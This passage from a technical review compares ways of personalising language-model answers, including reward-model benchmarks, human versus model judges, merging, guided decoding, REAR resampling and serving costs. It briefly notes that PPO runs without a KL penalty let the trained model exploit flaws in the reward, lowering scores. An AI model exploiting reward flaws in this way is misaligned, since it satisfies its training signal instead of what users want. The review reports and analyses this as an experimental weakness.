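A reward model that does well on fixed pairs may still guide generation poorly. Ma and colleagues checked this with six reward models and a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. Each reward model chose the best of 16 answers in the best-of-N test and supplied the training reward in the PPO test. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, then scored the resulting answers against the users' rubrics. The table averages the results over the three subject areas.

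| Reward model | Accuracy on the benchmark | Best-of-16 score | PPO score |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The most accurate reward model led to the best answers with both best-of-N and PPO, but the least accurate one, which was only slightly better than guessing, came second with both. The rank correlation between accuracy and answer quality was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO. For two earlier personalised test sets, drawn from Chatbot Arena and PRISM, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14.

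Six models are too few to support the strong claim by Ma and colleagues that their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will perform in practice. A random ordering would match the best-of-N ranking at least as well as the benchmark's ordering does about a third of the time, and the PPO ranking about a quarter of the time. They also report higher values, 0.92 and 0.93, for NDCG, but this measure gives extra credit for getting the top of the ranking right, and a random ordering puts the best of six models first one time in six. Their confidence intervals concern the accuracy of each reward model and don't account for the small number of models.

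The PPO runs also had no KL penalty, so nothing discouraged the language model from exploiting flaws in the reward. Training with two of the reward models lowered the average score below the untrained model's 0.136. A reward model's ranking could change with the KL penalty that most methods use.

The rubric judge preferred the same answer as the human annotators in 97.5% of the benchmark pairs, but Ma and colleagues had built those pairs so that the two answers differed sharply. Sixteen answers from one small model probably differ much less, and the judge's agreement with people on such answers is unknown.

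### Three stages of human judgement

Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, studied systems that learn about a user from past conversations and then use that information in the prompt for a new answer. Their dataset contains 550 conversations from 50 real users, mostly or entirely from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Three annotators from Prolific, a platform for recruiting study participants, judged each stage of the process:

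1. extracting lasting facts and preferences from a user's conversations (5,949 judgements);
2. deciding which of them matter for a new prompt (11,919 judgements);
3. using the relevant ones to write a better answer (1,101 judgements).

In the first stage, Llama-3.3-70B listed attributes such as "user is a Java developer". Annotators found more of these doubtful or wrong for real conversations than for the synthetic ones that many personalisation tests use, a difference of 22 percentage points. More than half the problems were overgeneralisations. For example, after one request for a translation, the model listed the user as learning French. Other errors came from treating the content of a task as a fact about the user, such as listing five years of marketing experience that appeared in a fictional cover letter.

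Many of these errors were easy to correct. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier on the human judgements and sent doubtful attributes back to the extraction model for revision. In a test on 250 attributes, the share that people accepted rose from 58% to over 90%.

For the second stage, annotators and five language models judged whether an attribute should affect the answer to a given prompt. Each annotator marked about 20% as relevant, while the models marked 40% to 60%. For a prompt about the difference between a mode and a scale in music theory, one small model marked the user's creativity as relevant. After training on the human judgements, it marked creativity as irrelevant to a basic definition.

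Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa averaged 0.43 between annotators, 0.60 between language models and 0.30 between models and annotators. Replacing one language model with another therefore does little to remedy circularity. Two models may agree because they make the same mistake, which would look like confirmation if GPT-4's verdicts were checked only against another model.

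### Personalised answers that people did not prefer

In the third stage, the language models received only attributes that most annotators considered relevant. Each model wrote one answer with this information and one without it. For each attribute, the annotators rated their preference between the two answers on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 was neutral and higher ratings favoured the personalised answer.

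In 54.6% of cases, they either preferred the generic answer or gave a neutral rating. The average rating was 3.18, slightly in favour of personalisation. Answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged a little above 3, while those from Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 averaged below it. Starting from correct, relevant information therefore didn't ensure a noticeably better answer.

The same five models also acted as judges, and all of them gave personalised answers higher ratings than people did.

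| Judge | Average rating | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 3.18 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |

Llama had the highest correlation with people but also overrated personalisation the most, so a judge can rank answers roughly correctly and still greatly exaggerate the benefit of personalisation. (In the paper's text, the proprietary models have the best correlations, which doesn't match these figures.)

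One reason may be that some models favour explicit personalisation. Several open-weight judges gave higher ratings to answers with phrases such as "Given your interest in machine learning". Such phrases made almost no difference to the annotators' ratings, and Claude rated answers that contained them lower. Across the five models, those that used these phrases more often in their own answers also tended to reward them more as judges, with a rank correlation of 0.90. If one of these models both writes and judges the answers, its preference for explicit personalisation will affect both the answers and their ratings.

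Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models on the human ratings, but these reached a rank correlation of only about 0.3. Part of the difficulty is that the annotators disagreed with each other, with a correlation of 0.33 between them. If that figure holds for every pair, a fourth, similar annotator's ratings would have a correlation of about 0.44 with the average of the other three. The reward models fall short of this, but by less than comparing them with a perfect score of 1 would suggest.

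The annotators judged what would suit other people, whose conversations they had read. They used attributes from each person's record and prompts from a separate instruction dataset. A user might welcome a detail that an annotator thought unnecessary, or find a reminder of an old conversation intrusive. Zhang and colleagues recognise this and argue that the user should ideally be the judge. Their results are good evidence that language models overrate personalisation compared with human readers, but weaker evidence of how often users would like the answers.

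The study also tested information placed in a prompt, and the attributes included facts about people as well as style preferences. So its 54.6% figure doesn't directly apply to merging or guided decoding.

### PRISM and people who judged their own answers

PRISM's participants came from many countries and gave their own preferences. Each also wrote a short statement of values and a system prompt describing how a model should behave, and rated the importance of qualities such as creativity, factuality and safety. One participant, a young woman living in Canada, wanted the model to be a loyal friend who is honest, concise and willing to point out mistakes.

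Researchers can use this record to test whether a method predicts a real person's choices, as the studies of LoRe, EXACT and VRF did. This test doesn't need simulated judges, but the record can't show whether the participant would have liked a new answer written by the method.

To evaluate new answers, Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4o stand in for the participants, using their written profiles, and told it to ignore which answer was better in general. They kept only prompts likely to divide opinion, and created alternatives by having another model revise an answer to suit a randomly selected participant. These choices make differences between users easier to detect, but probably also make them larger than in everyday use. The profiles also omit a lot. For example, the Canadian participant's statement doesn't indicate whether she would rather read a list or a paragraph, so GPT-4o has to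 infer her preference.

PReF's volunteer study, which found a 67% win rate over GPT-4o, is a more direct test because the people whose choices shaped the answers also judged them. The volunteers did not know which comparisons were used to learn their preferences and which to evaluate the answers, so they had little reason to change how they chose. However, they judged short answers to questions from a public test set, rather than to their own questions that they needed answered. Someone may enjoy a witty explanation in a study but find it tiresome while trying to fix a computer.

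The uncertainty in the 67% comes mainly from differences between people. The reported margin of error is 9.6 points, but it would be about 4.5 if all the comparisons, 15 from each of 28 volunteers, were independent. If the larger margin reflects variation between volunteers, their individual win rates had a standard deviation of about 26 points, roughly twice what chance alone would produce. Doubling the number of volunteers would reduce the margin to about 6.8 points, while asking each volunteer an unlimited number of questions would reduce it only to about 8.5.

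## Comparison with prompting and resampling, and the cost of serving many users

Preference prompting, which tells the model what the user wants, is the simplest way to personalise an answer. It needs no experts, value networks or reward models, so merging and guided decoding are worth the extra work only if users prefer their results. Many papers compare their method only with a base model that is given no information about the user, so they don't test this.

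### How far the methods were ahead of a prompt

In the 2023 experiments by Jang and colleagues, GPT-4 chose Personalized Soups over preference prompting in 55% of comparisons, excluding ties. It chose Prompted-MORL, which trains the model to follow the preference sentences, over prompting alone by only 51% to 49%. Crowdworkers saw a larger difference and chose Prompted-MORL 56% of the time. They also slightly preferred ordinary RLHF, which received no preference, to the prompted model (53% to 47%), so Tulu-7B probably followed the instructions badly.

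Chen and colleagues report a smaller gap between PAD and a prompt. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each method's answers to the base model's.

| Prompts and target | Method | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized Soups, one quality at a time | Prompting | 70% | 90% | 74% | 78% |
| | PAD | 74% | 92% | 88% | 84% |
| Personalized Soups, all three | Prompting | 70% | 87% | 71% | 76% |
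| | PAD | 63% | 87% | 83% | 78% |
| HelpSteer2, one quality at a time | Prompting | 56% | 82% | 86% | 75% |
| | PAD | 62% | 87% | 92% | 80% |
| HelpSteer2, all three | Prompting | 51% | 82% | 47% | 60% |
| | PAD | 43% | 77% | 88% | 69% |

Humour accounts for much of PAD's lead. When both methods aimed at all three qualities, prompting did at least as well as PAD on helpfulness and harmlessness with both sets of prompts. PAD's nine-point lead on HelpSteer2 comes entirely from humour, where its win rate was 88% and prompting's was 47%. That gap is too large to be due to chance, even with only 50 prompts, but most of the other gaps are not. A model prompted to be helpful, harmless and humorous at once may drop the jokes, whereas PAD's score favours them at every token.

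The base model in these tests was a version of Llama-3-8B trained only with supervised fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues didn't compare PAD with prompting Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta trained more thoroughly to follow instructions, so it is unclear how much of PAD's lead would remain against a model that follows its prompt well.

### Principles written from a user's choices

A language model can also write the prompt from a user's choices. Shen and colleagues compared Bayesian Pairwise Merging (BPM) with one such method, Inverse Constitutional AI. A separate model, gpt-oss-20b, read the simulated user's choices and wrote principles to explain them. The researchers then put these principles in the system prompt of either the base model or the uniform merge. The table shows how often the simulated users preferred BPM's answers, again excluding undecided pairs.

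| BPM compared with | Choices | Radiology summaries | Image captions | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with principles | 100 | 63.9% | 50.2% | 52.0% |
| | 500 | 73.2% | 60.3% | 61.0% |
| Uniform merge with principles | 100 | 74.4% | 48.2% | 44.0% |
| | 500 | 88.6% | 59.5% | 52.6% |

With 100 choices, adding principles to the uniform merge gave better stories than BPM and very slightly better captions. Even the base model with principles roughly matched BPM on captions. With 500 choices, BPM did better in every comparison.

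The principles may have become worse as the record grew. On summaries, BPM's win rate against the base model without principles stayed at 77%, but its win rate against the base model with principles rose from 64% to 73%. The pattern was the same for captions, though this comparison is again indirect. The model may have condensed 500 choices poorly into a short list, whereas a statistical estimate of the weights can use each new choice.

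Shen and colleagues left out two useful comparisons. One would add the principles to BPM's own merge, to test whether the coefficients contribute anything the text does not. The other would put the simulated user's description directly into the generating model's prompt, as preference prompting normally does.

The generating models, from 2025 and 2026, have only 2 to 4 billion parameters. Principles did worst on summaries, which used the smallest model, but the tasks also differ in other ways.

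### Why better instruction following would shrink the advantage

In the earlier example, Ana's average reward was 0.41 from the base model and 0.76 from her own optimum. Suppose a merged model gives her 0.66, which is 0.25 more than the unprompted base model. If the base model follows instructions poorly and a prompt raises her reward only to 0.50, merging is still 0.16 better. But if a stronger model reaches 0.70 with the same prompt, merging is 0.04 worse.

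Merging could still be useful as models improve, because experts trained from a stronger base model would probably improve too, and a merged model can also receive a prompt. The relevant test is whether merging or guidance improves a model that already has the best available prompt. Either might help with a preference that is hard to put into words, or one that needs an exact degree, such as slightly more detail than usual.

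Prompting also leaves room for improvement on frontier models. In the study by Zhang, Liu and August, annotators rated GPT-5.4's and Claude Sonnet 4.6's personalised answers only slightly above the generic ones, even though the prompts contained relevant information about the user. But that information may have been of little use for those questions, in which case merging wouldn't have helped either. The direct comparisons of merging or guided decoding with prompting described here all use models with at most 8 billion parameters, so their results may not hold for much larger ones.

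### REAR: scoring answers with and without the preference

Resampling methods such as best-of-N can also keep the preference in the prompt, but they need a way to score the answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REAR*, get the score from the language model itself, by computing each answer's log-probability with and without the preference in the prompt. For question x, preference p and answer y, the score is

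log π(y | x) + g · [log π(y | x, p) − log π(y | x)]

The first term measures how well the answer suits the question, and the bracket measures how much the preference raises the answer's probability. (The paper writes λ for g and allows later tokens to count less.) With g = 1, the score is the prompted model's log-probability. Zhang and colleagues use g = 20, which puts far more emphasis on the preference. Drift uses the same kind of log-ratio to change each token, whereas REAR uses it to rank text the model has already written.

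For example, suppose a user asks for enjoyable ways to study mathematics but dislikes turning study into a game. In this example with invented numbers, an answer about quiz games has a log-probability of −40 without the preference and −41 with it, while an answer about study groups has −44 without it and −43 with it. At g = 1, the quiz-game answer scores higher, at −41 against −43. At g = 20, it scores −60 and the study-group answer scores −24. The study-group answer ranks first when g is above 2.

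Zhang and colleagues derive the score by splitting the reward that the prompted model maximises into a question reward and a preference reward. This split is true almost by definition, because the preference reward can be whatever the question reward leaves out. So the derivation doesn't guarantee that the log-ratio measures what the user wants. For example, an answer that opens with "Since you dislike games" would be very unlikely without the preference in the prompt, so it could score highly even if the rest were poor.

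The main tests used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and every method had access to the user's preference in the conversation. PrefEval, which supplies the first three columns, tests whether a model follows preferences that the user stated or implied earlier. Multifaceted Bench scores answers against a rubric written for each case.

| Method | Explicit preference | Implicit choice | Implicit preference | Multifaceted Bench |
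|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 67.0 | 71.5 | 12.0 | 75.3 |
| Linear Alignment | 64.2 | 78.0 | 12.8 | 75.6 |
| Amulet | 68.5 | 70.4 | 13.1 | 75.4 |
| Best of 16, judged by the same model | 69.0 | 74.7 | 12.9 | 76.1 |
| Best of 16 with REAR | 74.1 | 78.2 | 16.2 | 76.3 |
| Tree search with REAR | 77.7 | 78.6 | 19.1 | 76.8 |

Linear Alignment and Amulet, two guided decoding methods, did not consistently outperform prompting. REAR did, especially with tree search, which scores partial answers and continues the most promising. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with g still at 20, tree search raised the explicit preference score from 74.6 to 86.4. The improvement on Multifaceted Bench was only about 1 point for each model. Language models judged the written answers, and they may reward open references to the user's preference more than people do.

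Prompting did much worse when other conversation separated the preference from the question. After five extra turns, the explicit preference score fell from 67.0 to 13.3 with the prompt alone and from 77.7 to 33.4 with REAR's tree search. After 100 turns, the scores were 4.0 and 7.2. REAR probably declines too because its score depends on the preference changing the model's predictions. If the preference barely changes them, the two log-probabilities are nearly equal and their difference is mostly noise. A simpler remedy might be to repeat the preference just before each question.

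### A small ranker for large pools

Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, argue that the base model can often already write an answer that suits the user, and that the difficulty is finding it. They sampled up to 64 answers per prompt from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and compared each one with a reference text, which they describe as the user's own writing. They measured similarity with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Picking the most similar answer gave steadily better scores as the pool grew. When general reward models picked the answer instead, the best of the four achieved at most 23% of that improvement, and less than 12% on eight of the nine datasets.

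Some of this apparent potential is probably luck. If 64 scores vary at random around the same average, the highest will typically be about 2.3 standard deviations above it, even if none of the answers is tailored to the user. A selector can exploit only the variation it can predict.

Ordinary reward models also take a lot of compute, because they have to read every candidate again. Ma and colleagues avoid this by separating the reading from the scoring. The generator has already processed the question, the user's profile and the answer, so they take its final hidden state (a list of numbers) at the end of each text. A small network f turns the three vectors into a score:

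score = f(h_question, h_profile, h_answer)

The default version of the network has 2.8 million parameters. It is trained on 64 sampled answers per prompt to predict each answer's ROUGE-L score relative to the others for the same prompt. A new user needs a profile but no preference labels.

This ranker beat the four general reward models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on all nine datasets. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same pools did better, but a 30-million-parameter ranker achieved between 45% and 94% of that model's improvement. The ranker also selected answers with higher scores than the general reward models did on BLEU, another measure of word overlap. The same answer scored highest on both BLEU and ROUGE-L in only 12% to 37% of pools, so the ranker had learned more than the peculiarities of one measure.

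However, the general reward models were not trained on these datasets. The ranker could gain an advantage by learning how headlines in a dataset usually look, without learning anything about individual users. Giving it another user's profile would show whether the advantage depends on knowing the user. Word overlap is also a doubtful measure for question answering, since people don't necessarily want answers that resemble their own writing. Ma and colleagues leave a study with human judges for future work.

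The ranker scores answers in about one ten-thousandth of the time an 8-billion-parameter reward model takes. This cuts the total time by only about half, because the system still has to generate 64 answers, and Ma and colleagues found that generating a pool of answers takes about as long as scoring it with such a reward model.

They also used the ranker to guide a single answer, which avoids generating a pool. When the model is uncertain about the next token, the method calculates which change in the hidden state would raise the ranker's score and shifts the token scores in that direction. Most of the benefit still requires a pool. Averaged over the datasets for each task, guidance did about as well as choosing from two to four samples for short texts and question answering, but worse than a single unguided sample for news headlines.

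Resampling did less well in Shen and colleagues' tests, where choosing among eight answers generated by the uniform merge did worse than BPM on every task. Their selector learned from only one user's choices and had a much smaller pool of answers to choose from.

### Letting the user pick from several answers

A system can also show the user several answers and let them choose. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, prove how well this can work without any information about the individual. For any number of answers k, there is a model from which k independent samples satisfy

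P(a random user prefers one of the k answers to a rival model's answer) ≥ k/(k + 1)

This guarantee holds for every prompt and every rival that gives one answer. It is 50% for one answer, 67% for two, 80% for four and 90% for nine, and no method can guarantee more in general.

The proof uses a game with k + 1 players, each of whom submits one answer. A player wins if a random user prefers that player's answer to all the others. If everyone draws answers from the same model, symmetry limits each player's chance of winning to 1/(k + 1). At equilibrium, no player can improve that chance by switching to another model. So an answer from any other model wins against k samples from the equilibrium model at most 1/(k + 1) of the time, and one of the samples wins the rest of the time.

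Suppose again that 60% of users want a short answer and 40% want a detailed one, and that these are the only two answers. A model trained to satisfy the majority always writes the short one, so drawing more samples adds nothing, and it wins only 60% of the time against a rival that writes the detailed answer. For k = 2, the equilibrium model writes the short answer 55% of the time. Both of its samples are short with probability 0.30, so it loses to a detailed answer 0.30 × 0.4 = 12% of the time. Both are detailed with probability 0.20, so it loses to a short answer 0.20 × 0.6 = 12% of the time. It therefore wins at least 88% of the time.

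The theorem covers populations in which each user ranks all the answers, and a probabilistic model that extends Bradley–Terry to choices among several answers. It assumes a finite set of possible answers and that users pick their favourite of the k answers offered, which requires reading all k. A provider could use a model to choose for them, but any errors it made would weaken the guarantee.

The guarantee also protects common tastes better than rare ones. A group's favourite answer is guaranteed to appear only if the group makes up more than 1/(k + 1) of users, so a taste shared by 1% would need k = 100. If a thousand users each had a different favourite, nearly all of them could go without theirs and the guarantee would still hold, because no other single answer would satisfy many of them.

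The advantage shrinks against a rival that also draws several samples. If both models draw four, the guarantee is only 50%. A model trained to give four answers has a guarantee of only 20% when it shows one, compared with 50% for a model trained to give one. Finding the right model is also a problem. Cai and Zheng note that there is no general proof that training a model against copies of itself reaches the equilibrium when k > 1.

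### Eight experts and a million users

Suppose a provider has a million users, a base model with 8 billion parameters and a library covering eight reward dimensions. Each adapter has 20 million parameters and takes up 40 megabytes. The table gives rough estimates under these assumptions. One pass means running the base model for one token. The lower figure for value guidance assumes 20 candidate tokens and value networks one-seventh the size of the base model.

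| Method | Training | Storage per user | Compute per output token | Serving different users in one batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference prompting | None | About 1 KB of text | 1 pass | Easy |
| Parameter merging | 8 experts | 32 bytes | 1 to 1.02 passes | Hard if the merge changes the base weights, easy if the adapters stay separate |
| Prediction mixing | 8 experts | 32 bytes | Up to 8 passes | Easy, but needs up to 8 times the working memory per conversation |
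| Value guidance | 8 value networks | 32 bytes | 24 to 161 passes | Possible, but every token waits for up to 160 value estimates |
| One adapter per user | 1 million adapters | 40 MB | Slightly over 1 pass | Hard, because every user needs different parameters |

A million users would require about 1 gigabyte of storage for prompts, 32 megabytes for preference weights or merge coefficients, and 40 terabytes for individual adapters.

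Merging is hard to batch if the server adds each user's update to the base weights, because every active user then needs a separate 16-gigabyte copy of the model. But the server can keep the eight adapters apart and compute each layer's output for input x as

W₀x + λ₁B₁(A₁x) + … + λ₈B₈(A₈x)

This gives exactly the same result as averaging the full updates. All users share the large matrices and differ only in the eight coefficients, so one batch can combine their requests. The eight adapters add about 2% to the arithmetic, but the slowdown would probably be larger because GPUs handle many small multiplications inefficiently. If each user had a separate adapter, a batch of 64 users would have to read about 2.6 gigabytes of adapter parameters at each step, compared with 0.32 gigabytes for the shared library.

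Training is the larger obstacle to individual adapters. If each took ten minutes to train on one processor, a million would take 19 processor-years, and an adapter would need retraining whenever its user's taste changed. The extra work can still be worthwhile, as it was for image captions in Shen and colleagues' experiments.

Value guidance requires the most compute, while PAD takes only two to three times as long as the base model. Resampling with REAR needs no training, but the model has to write 16 answers and then process each one again without the preference. The user also can't start reading until the system has chosen an answer.

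Prompting also adds computation. If a question and its answer each take 300 tokens, a 200-token profile increases the number of tokens to process by a third. The model can process the profile's tokens in parallel, so response time increases by less than that. A server can save the results of processing the profile, but for a model built like Llama-3-8B this takes about 26 megabytes per user, nearly as much as an adapter.

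The table omits the work of learning what users want. If BPM needs 100 comparisons from each user to set their coefficients, a million users would have to make 100 million. Writing a sentence about one's preferences takes much less effort than making 100 comparisons.

### What each method needs from the provider

Preference prompting works through any interface that accepts text, so a user or an outside developer can apply it without the provider's help. Two ChatGPT features personalise answers by giving the model text about the user. Custom instructions, which OpenAI introduced in July 2023, let users state their preferences once for all conversations. Memory, which OpenAI began testing in February 2024, saves details for later conversations.

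The other methods need more access to the model. Parameter merging requires the experts' parameters, and Ma and colleagues' ranker requires the generator's hidden states. VAS and PAD need the probabilities of the most likely next tokens and a way to continue from the token they choose. Han and colleagues had this access to GPT-3.5. An outside developer might have to send a separate request for every token, so a 300-token answer would take 300 requests.

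REAR needs the log-probability of a finished answer under a prompt that didn't produce it. An interface that gives probabilities only for the tokens it generates would supply the answer's score under the prompt that includes the user's preference, but not under the prompt that omits it. A provider running its own model doesn't face these restrictions, so they mainly affect outside developers, who also can't prevent a provider from changing the model or withdrawing the probabilities.
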